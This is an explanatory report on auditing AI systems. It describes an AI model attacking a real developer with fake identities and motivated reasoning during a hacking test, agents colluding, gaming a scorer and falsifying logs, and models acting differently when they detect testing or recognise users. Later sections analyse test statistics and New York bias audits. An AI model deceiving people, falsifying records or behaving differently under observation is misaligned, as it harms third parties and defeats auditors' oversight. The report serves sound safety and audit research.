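AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the developers for characters in the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) restarted the run just before the model submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators added evidence to this summary that the developer was a real person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

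After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. But when the investigators let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. A safety test made up only of questions would have made this model seem much safer than it was.

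Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the developer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the developer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning" and think training that rewards finishing tasks may have caused it, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they lack details of Anthropic's training.

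They then tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or lower for the other four, which included Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

These rates are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of samples. Anthropic's newer models did so much more often, and may have behaved better because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were genuine.

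### Anthropic's response

In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's first comment, that the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. Bot Mutiny reported that by October the company had called its model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never before seen its models try this kind of manipulation on real people.

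Anthropic's own replays partly explain AISI's results. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% if Anthropic made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up. AISI made its edits just before the model submitted the code, when it had already settled on a plan, so momentum could explain why it ignored 16 of them. But the two teams also edited different things, and a model may give more weight to its own earlier reasoning than to a fact in a summary.

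The company added that the mistaken instructions had made it very hard, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules, and that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Both points make a repeat in ordinary use less likely, but they are less reassuring about future tests, because testers will still want to switch the safeguards off.

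AISI has given METR transcripts and access for an independent review of its work, which seems wise because AISI was investigating an incident it had helped to cause.

### Reviews of what developers concluded about themselves

Some outside reviewers start from a developer's own safety assessment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

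METR repeated the exercise for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR was uncertain about this because the model might recognise artificial tests and behave well in them. Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not do much on its own was a small survey of employees, which METR doubted would reliably reveal new abilities.

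METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Some of the answers led METR to drop or soften objections, and others revealed new problems. An automated scan for bad incentives in the model's training had failed on 4% of the training environments, though Anthropic later had people review those. An experiment on covert sabotage had a flawed method, and METR wondered whether other experiments had undetected flaws. It also suspected that the model had misbehaved in ways nobody had yet detected.

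This suspicion proved correct. In January 2026, two months before the review, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real computer systems during a cybersecurity test, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three other such incidents. Anthropic explained in September that this search had missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Staff had come across the set in August while gathering material for METR to investigate. Having to hand over evidence was enough to expose the gap, without any analysis by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

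The discovery weakens one of the reasons for METR's March conclusion but does not overturn it, because the conclusion concerned the released model. METR had written that it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. At the time, Anthropic's files contained an unread record of a serious incident with an earlier version.

Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it, but they are unlikely to discover a missing transcript. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

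OpenAI gave outsiders more access after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work.

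This investigation added to OpenAI's account but did not check it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement excluded the company's investigation and planned repairs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the reports came out on the same day. Platformer pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to give outside investigators access.

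In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the log so that it showed a different command from the one they had run. The falsifications were small, but they matter to any auditor who relies on records. An auditor who suspects a doctored log would normally suspect the company's staff, and in these cases the AI system had altered it.

### What a conformity audit would have caught

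None of the main reviews described here was a conformity audit, that is, an audit against set criteria.

| Review | Access | Who paid | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Queries to services on public sale | Academic research, though Gebru worked at Microsoft | No standard; compared groups and companies |
| Epic's sepsis program | Its scores and the patients' records at one hospital | Academic research at a customer of Epic | No standard; compared with Epic's own figures |
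| AISI's work on Mythos 5 | The model without filters, its full reasoning and unredacted transcripts | The UK government, through AISI | No standard; compared with the scope of the exercise |
| METR on Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, an internal review and answers to questions | METR's standard policy is to take no payment | Anthropic's own claims |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days on site and more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts | OpenAI paid nothing | No standard; seven agreed questions |

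METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report comes closest to an audit because METR graded the evidence and reasoning behind each of Anthropic's claims, although Anthropic had chosen the claims.

A conformity audit could easily have missed the fault reported in *Gender Shades*. An auditor in 2017 might have asked whether a company had tested its software on a recognised set of photographs. A company that had used IJB-A could have said yes, since hardly anyone had yet thought to ask how many darker-skinned women the set contained.

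An audit against a standard might have done much better with Epic's program. If the standard had required hospitals to test any prediction software on their own patients before relying on it, an auditor could have checked for that test in an afternoon, without measuring the AUC. Any hospital that hadn't run the test would have had to measure the AUC itself or switch the program off.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before release but admitted in September that this testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had run alignment tests, kept the results and acted on them would probably have passed the company.

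Supporters of conformity audits, such as ForHumanity, can reply with good reason that an audit can show that a control is missing, that nobody is responsible for a decision or that no one kept a record of it, while testing a system does not. UK AISI, for example, concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and learned of the attack only because its security team noticed unusual traffic through Tor. In some runs the instructions ruled out the intended solution. An auditor could have found all of this without running a model, by asking who had last approved the internet access, who was watching the runs and whether anyone had confirmed that the task was possible.

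The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed are an even simpler example. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the test environment and mistakenly left it connected. Anyone could have discovered the connection by trying to open a web page from inside the environment. ForHumanity would class that check as physical testing, and a criterion requiring it could easily be answered yes or no. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

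Audits are also better suited than outside research to following up on promises. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set out plans for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. An annual auditor could check next year whether OpenAI had carried them out, whereas outside researchers might never return to the subject.

Sealed test environments and replays protect against different things. A sealed environment would have kept Mythos 5 away from real people, but nobody would have learned that the model was willing to deceive them. AISI's replays revealed a good deal about the model, but AISI could not have learned from them beforehand that the environment needed to be sealed.

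However, the public record probably makes open-ended research look more effective than it is compared with conformity audits. Researchers publish when they find something striking, and tests that find nothing attract little notice. A conformity auditor usually reports deficiencies to the company in private, and the company may repair them before anyone else learns of them. Counting famous discoveries is therefore a poor way to judge which method finds more faults for the money.

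Research findings can also become audit criteria. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A standard could require every frontier developer to run such an exercise, and an auditor could confirm that they did. But if newer models behave well partly because they recognise such tests, as Järviniemi and colleagues think possible, a developer could meet the requirement with a model that would still attack real people.

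## What a passed audit leaves unknown

A company can pass an honest, competent audit and still sell a system that does serious harm. One reason is that the auditor examines only what the contract and the audit criteria cover. Another is that no auditor can test every use of a system or foresee every change to it. Auditors can narrow most of these gaps, but doing so is usually expensive.

### Risks outside the boundary

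The auditee usually draws the boundary of the audit, and the auditor has no duty to report on anything outside it. Auditors who want a wider boundary may not get one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics in which the auditors covered only one product because they could not get access to other tools. The auditors wrote that understanding what they were not auditing was as important as defining what they were. An employer that used the product alongside other screening tools would have learned nothing from the audit about the combination.

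Security has a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may protect its public service well, with logins, usage limits and checks for abuse, but leave its stored model weights or training computers exposed. An auditor who examined only the public service would pass it, but its protections would be useless once someone had stolen the weights. At least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft.

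The best remedy is to let auditors widen the scope when they find something worrying, and to have them list what they left out and why, including any refusal of access. The list can only include systems the auditor knows about, so an auditor could also compare the company's inventory of AI systems with its bills for computing and outside models. This would probably reveal a chat assistant nobody had mentioned.

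### Harms the criteria leave out

An auditor working to a standard need only check what the standard requires. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered by company policies and by recent laws. Company policies and the EU's code of practice partly covered harm that emerges from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the encouragement of self-harm. The California and New York laws on frontier AI did not cover it at all, so someone auditing a chatbot developer against either law could finish the audit without examining this kind of harm.

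Criteria can also leave a bad assumption unexamined. Entrepreneur's *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough* describes a system that had passed review and handled hundreds of thousands of cases before a flaw in how it averaged income over time produced false debt notices and forced the programme to close. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. Averaged over the whole year, that is $1,000 a fortnight. Software that assumes steady earnings would flag $1,000 of hidden income in every fortnight for which this person truthfully reported none. If the criterion required only that the software apply its formula correctly, the auditor would have to pass the software.

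Auditors need some time to look for problems that no criterion covers. Brundage and colleagues want to keep loosely structured red-teaming because it finds failures that nobody thought to list. Complaints from the people a system assesses are another good source. A pass-or-fail scheme such as ForHumanity's has no obvious place for such problems, since the company has not violated any criterion. The auditor could report them separately.

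### Good records of bad decisions

Documents can show that a committee met, heard both sides and signed a decision, but not that it decided well. For example, the committee's recorded reasons for rating employment gaps a low risk do not show that the rating was sound.

An auditor who doubts a committee's judgement can compare its past ratings with what happened afterwards. Suppose a company has rated 200 releases "low risk", which it defines as less than a 1% chance of a serious complaint within a year. If the ratings were accurate, fewer than two releases on average would lead to such a complaint. If 14 did, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. This check requires a few years of records and harms that somebody noticed, so an auditor can learn little from it about how well a frontier developer judges the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

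For newer risks, Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators write down their questions, measures and thresholds for success before seeing any results. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result, though evaluators can still choose the wrong questions. Brundage and colleagues also want to know how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If two competent auditors read the same file and only one passes the company, a buyer should place less confidence in either verdict.

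### How much clean tests can prove

Testing a system avoids some of the weaknesses of paperwork, but a limited number of tests can only prove so much. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and an auditor runs *n* independent tests that resemble real use. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

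(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests of AI models.

This rule explains the earlier chatbot example, in which 3,000 tests without a failure were still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. The table shows how slowly the bound falls as the number of tests grows. Its first two rows use the number of questions in two public test sets, AdvBench and the version of SafetyBench that Kaur examined.

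| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance that a system failing 1 time in 1,000 passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 | less than 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 10 | practically zero |

Kim, Gu and colleagues note that the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability sounds trivial but can mean 1,000 failures per million queries instead of 10. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to support the higher figure. A less precise benchmark score may not show the difference. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) multiplies each model's measured failure rate by the number of queries it is likely to receive, and finds that models with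 comparable scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

Clean results are still good evidence against common failures. An auditor needs only 299 of them to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at the same level of confidence. They are weaker evidence against rare harms, which for frontier models include some of the worst. Kaur considers an auditor deciding whether a system has a given harm rate or half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not double the odds in favour of the lower one. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

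### When the tests do not resemble use

The bound applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects every applicant who writes dates in a certain foreign format, and none of the auditor's 3,000 CVs uses that format. The software would pass every test, and it would pass again on another 3,000 CVs from the same source. If one real applicant in ten uses the format, the software wrongly rejects 100,000 people in a million, a hundred times the bound. Without some reason to think that the tests resemble real use, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in practice.

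The questions in safety benchmarks can differ greatly from those people ask chatbots. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real questions. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark questions were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. However, the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers, so the comparison shows only that they differ from ordinary questions. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

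An audit's result can also depend on how its questions are phrased. The UK's AISI tested whether 17 text models and six speech models would disclose that they were AI. When the situation was ambiguous, only 31% of people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the models' responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An auditor who wrote every question in the same style could therefore get a misleading result for every model tested.

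The tests also have to be independent. If an auditor writes 25 versions of each of 120 questions, the resulting 3,000 tests are not independent, because a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. The formula for auditors with correlated errors also applies here. If the results for different versions of a question have a correlation of only 0.1, each set of 25 is equivalent to about 7.4 independent tests, and all 3,000 to about 880. The bound then rises to roughly 3,400 failures in a million, though Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

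Asking each question only once causes a different problem, because a model's answers vary. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question one time in 20, a single trial will miss it 95% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) put the same prompts to models up to 100 times. Estimated failure rates began near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. Failures occurred about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to make answers least random. Repeats help find unreliable answers, but an auditor cannot count 100 answers to one question as 100 independent tests.

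Auditors can learn more from a limited number of tests by concentrating on the cases most likely to fail and then correcting for the skewed sample. DNV, a certification company, describes this method, importance sampling, for robots and other physical AI systems. In the hiring example, 2% of graduates have an employment gap, so a random sample of 3,000 CVs would contain only about 60 with gaps. The auditor could instead test 1,500 CVs with gaps and 1,500 without. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 150 of the first group, or 10%, and none of the second. Weighting each group by its real share of applicants gives the earlier rates of 0.2% for graduates and 3% for the hospital, where 30% of applicants have gaps. The same tests can serve both employers if the auditor thinks to test CVs with gaps and knows how common gaps are among each employer's applicants.

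Skilled attackers may be more efficient still. Suppose a red team would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a particular system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence that a system fails once in 2,000 uses rather than once in 1,000. A real red team would have to measure its own success rates on systems already known to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur finds that developers often build unsafe models suitable for this but almost never report how often their testers break them.

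### Changes after the certificate

Even a thorough audit describes the system only as it was when the auditor examined it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Even if the model stays the same, the system's behavior may change when a company alters the model's standing instructions, loosens a filter, connects a new tool or routes some customers to a cheaper model. In AISI's study of whether models disclose that they are AI, the best text model did so 92% of the time when asked directly, but a single instruction against disclosure brought even the best models below 30%. A company could therefore pass an audit of its chatbot's honesty and invalidate the result the next day by adding one such instruction.

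How long such a change goes unnoticed depends on how often somebody checks. Suppose the hiring software ranks 10,000 applicants a day, and an update makes it wrongly reject one more in every 1,000, or ten a day. If the update is equally likely to happen at any point in the year, the next annual audit will come six months later on average, after about 1,800 wrongful rejections. Quarterly retesting would cut that to about 460. But a retest with 3,000 representative CVs has a 5% chance of missing the fault, which would then go undetected for another three months.

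Continuous monitoring is faster but not instant. If someone checked 100 rankings every day, they would find the first wrongful rejection after about ten days on average, by which time the software would have made about 100. The company would also need someone who could recognize a wrongful rejection. Automatic monitoring works better for things a computer can easily measure, such as an edited instruction, a disabled filter or a sudden drop in the share of women selected.

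Brundage and colleagues suggest checking more often the things that change faster. They propose a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a further review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the system's settings and behaviour. Each certificate would specify the model version and safety settings it depends on, and would lapse or go under review when the company made a material change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

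As under ForHumanity's rules, it is hard to decide which changes are material. A rule that treats every edit as material would leave a company that updates its software weekly without a valid certificate for most of the year, while a loose rule would let a company transform its product through fifty small updates. Quarterly retesting would help catch the combined effect of changes too small to trigger a review, though the auditor would need new questions each time.

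### Parts that pass alone and fail together

The hiring software might use one program to read CVs and another to rank them. When the first program can't read a date, it correctly marks the applicant's experience as "unknown". The second ranks complete records fairly but treats "unknown" as zero years. Each program could pass its own audit, even though together they would put experienced applicants with unreadable dates at the bottom of the list.

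Aircraft makers have audited how parts fit together since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues use the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, to show what can happen when such checks fail. Boeing had put updated flight-control software into service without adequate review, and pilots had not learned how to counter its errors. Testing the software alone could not have revealed the gap in the pilots' training.

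In their August 2026 review, Davis and colleagues looked for AI audits that examine these connections. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of these, 38 proposed or outlined an approach rather than applying an existing one. Only 17 covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, although companies build these systems into other products most often. Forty of the 58 assessed technical performance, but only six assessed whether the parts were compatible, five whether anything was missing, and four whether someone had clear authority over decisions.

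The audits were also weak by the standards of aviation. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor" for anyone involved, fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits had no independent outsider. The reviewers searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, and excluded standards published by ISO and the IEEE, an engineering body. The counts therefore describe research rather than commercial practice and do not cover the past two years, but they are still good evidence that the methods were immature at the time of the search.

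The review found the least about connections between companies. Auditors tended to assess the supplier's model and the customer's product separately, and only 15 of the 58 documents described a direct role for outside vendors. For example, Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. An auditor could have examined both Claude and Belo's software without considering what would happen if Belo lost access to Claude.

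Finding faults of this kind requires testing the whole system. The auditor could follow real applications, including some with unreadable dates, from the uploaded CV to the recruiter's decision, and repeat this whenever a supplier changed a component. They could also switch off each supplier's service in turn to see what happened. But tracing a fault into a supplier's model would require the supplier's cooperation, which a small customer has little power to demand from a frontier developer.

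### Models that respond to who is asking

These tests all rely on a system behaving much the same way for an auditor as for anyone else. But models can often tell when they are being tested, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, which reported on a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this openly in a 2025 test that its evaluators later called "somewhat clumsy", responding that it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening (Fortune, 2025).

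In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce published a study of a related problem, in which models respond to the user's identity. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can include the user's email address in the text the model reads. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 identities in this way, along with a short note on each person's background. There were 70 each of well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and invented members of the American public. The models did four tasks, with about 100 items each, in which the user's identity should have made no difference. They predicted what they would do in an ethical dilemma, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded other answers and responded to borderline harmful requests.

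On average, the differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem, than with ordinary users. It also graded 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. It was more likely to reason before answering, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. It refused outright about as often with both groups.

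Some individuals had a much larger effect. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. For the linguist Emily Bender, Claude treated such requests as suspicious 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues see no sign that anyone sought this treatment or that developers intended it. They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 were less confident with Askell, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin.

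These results do not show that models deceive auditors. The study mostly measured stated confidence, grades and single replies rather than conduct in long or dangerous tasks, and an average shift of 1.4 points would seldom change an audit's verdict. The reasoning traces are more worrying. The newest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user or the possibility of a test in fewer than 3% of their traces, whereas Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, mentioned the user in 30%. The changes in behaviour persisted, so an auditor who reads a model's reasoning now gets less warning of them.

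Researchers disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objected that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate problems. Developers need to know whether a new model will help with a cyberattack before they release it, but nobody can confirm that test results hold outside the test without samples of real use. Steinhardt admitted that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

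Auditors can borrow the study's method by running each test several times, once under their real names and the rest under the names of ordinary customers, and reporting any difference. Telling Claude that the answer it was grading came from another model narrowed the gap in grades but did not close it, whereas three of four detailed marking schemes did. Auditors with white-box access could also look inside the model. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues) found that several chatbots represent the user internally in a form researchers can read. Reading it might reveal what a model has inferred about an auditor even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

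### How people misread certificates

An auditor may have examined only one component, with one group of users, the previous spring. A buyer who sees the word "certified" may still assume that it covers the whole product, every kind of user and the current version. Specialists make a similar mistake. Davis and colleagues found that many of the documents they reviewed equated a model's accuracy with the performance of the whole system. One was presented as an audit of systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only the models.

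People may also overestimate how many companies with poor risk management an audit screens out. Suppose 100 companies have sound risk management and 100 don't. If 95 of the sound companies and 80 of the others pass, then 80 of the 175 certified companies, or 46%, don't deserve their certificates. A buyer can't work out this percentage from a certificate alone. Certification bodies should at least publish how many companies fail, although a high failure rate wouldn't prove that the right ones had failed.

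Developers' own reports of test results are often too vague to interpret. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot work out how often a user would see a harmful response.

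Kaur wants developers to report what they counted as one trial, how many trials were independent and what upper bound the result supports. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to add the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, their reservations and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. If the company publishes a summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair.

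For the hiring software, all this could fit into a short paragraph. The auditor might report that version 4.2, tested in March, ranked 3,000 CVs chosen at random from the past year's applicants for graduate jobs and wrongly rejected none. With 95% confidence, it wrongly rejects no more than about 1 in 1,000 such applicants. The report would add that the auditor did not test the chat assistant because the company refused access, and that the conclusion would no longer apply if the company changed the model, its instructions or the kind of job. A hospital looking for nurses could then see that the auditor had not tested the software on applicants for nursing jobs.

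## What compulsory audits have produced in New York and the EU

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish an outside auditor's figures on how their hiring software treats applicants of different sexes and races. The EU requires much more of its largest online platforms, which since late 2024 have had to publish a yearly audit of how well they comply with the Digital Services Act. In both places, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The published reports are some of the best evidence available of what companies and auditors do when audits are compulsory.

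### New York's bias audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes New York's Local Law 144 as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion, and which "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A tool meets that last condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

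Suppose two employers buy the same CV-ranking program. If one treats the ranking as decisive and the other treats it as one factor among several, only the first needs an audit under New York City's law. The duty falls on the employer rather than the seller, so a company like Workday would not have to audit its products, though some of its customers might.

A covered employer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor works out how often the tool favours each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer posts a summary on its website and tells candidates beforehand that a tool will assess them. Candidates may ask for another kind of assessment, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The audit does not cover age or disability,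 so it would address only race among the three grounds on which Derek Mobley sued Workday.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The women's ratio just passes the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators have long used, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. This rule of thumb does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

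Suppose another 40 people applied without giving their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The auditor must report how many such people there were but leaves them out of the ratio, so the published figure would be 0.8 whatever their sex. If all 40 were women, then 50 of 140 women advanced, or about 36%, and the ratio for all applicants would be 0.71. If all 40 were men, it would be 0.93. In the worst case for women, the 10 who advanced were men and the 30 who did not were women, and the ratio would be 0.56.

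Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did so, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43, but the audit would not show this.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes that figure, and may keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the city relied mainly on publicity. Applicants were supposed to use the figures to decide where to apply, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer software.

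### Who publishes an audit

Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find the figures. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, in October and November 2023. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report.

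Some of the other 95% of the 391 employers may not have used such a tool, and others may have used one that they considered outside the law's scope. Others may have done an audit but hidden it in an obscure part of their website, or decided not to post it. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so a missing audit does not show that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because nobody outside the companies knows how many should have published an audit. When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

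*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) traces the problem partly to lobbying. Its review of 46 public comments on the draft rules found that hiring platforms and software sellers considered the law too broad, and that the sellers lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil-society groups repeatedly asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept the wording.

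Employers that do have an audit may also choose not to publish it if the results are bad. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

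An employer's lawyer could easily recommend publishing nothing. Fines for one continuing violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Publishing nothing also gives regulators less reason to investigate.

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, made a larger collection. They searched from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, including audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

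That result is compatible with nine in 386, because the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. One low ratio among 30 may be due to chance, especially for a small group, so neither percentage establishes how many tools discriminate.

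### What the figures rest on

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. The auditors had little trouble with the calculation. Getting the data was harder, because the law binds employers but the software's sellers often hold the records. One interviewee called the seller "our only adversarial or third party" and described having to be aggressive to get anything. Confidentiality agreements between sellers and employers also made the data harder to get.

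The city gave little guidance on which records to use. The same interviewee said a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the country is about half male and half female. City rules forbid guessing people's sex or race, but the interviewees said some auditors still guessed them from names. The interviewees chose to take part, and some auditors with published reports declined, so these accounts show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

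The interviewees also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. The law rules out a financial stake in the employer or the tool but specifies little else. Some interviewees gave clients advice as well as audits, which ForHumanity would forbid. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they wanted to be free to advise. A few early audits came from another department of the employer.

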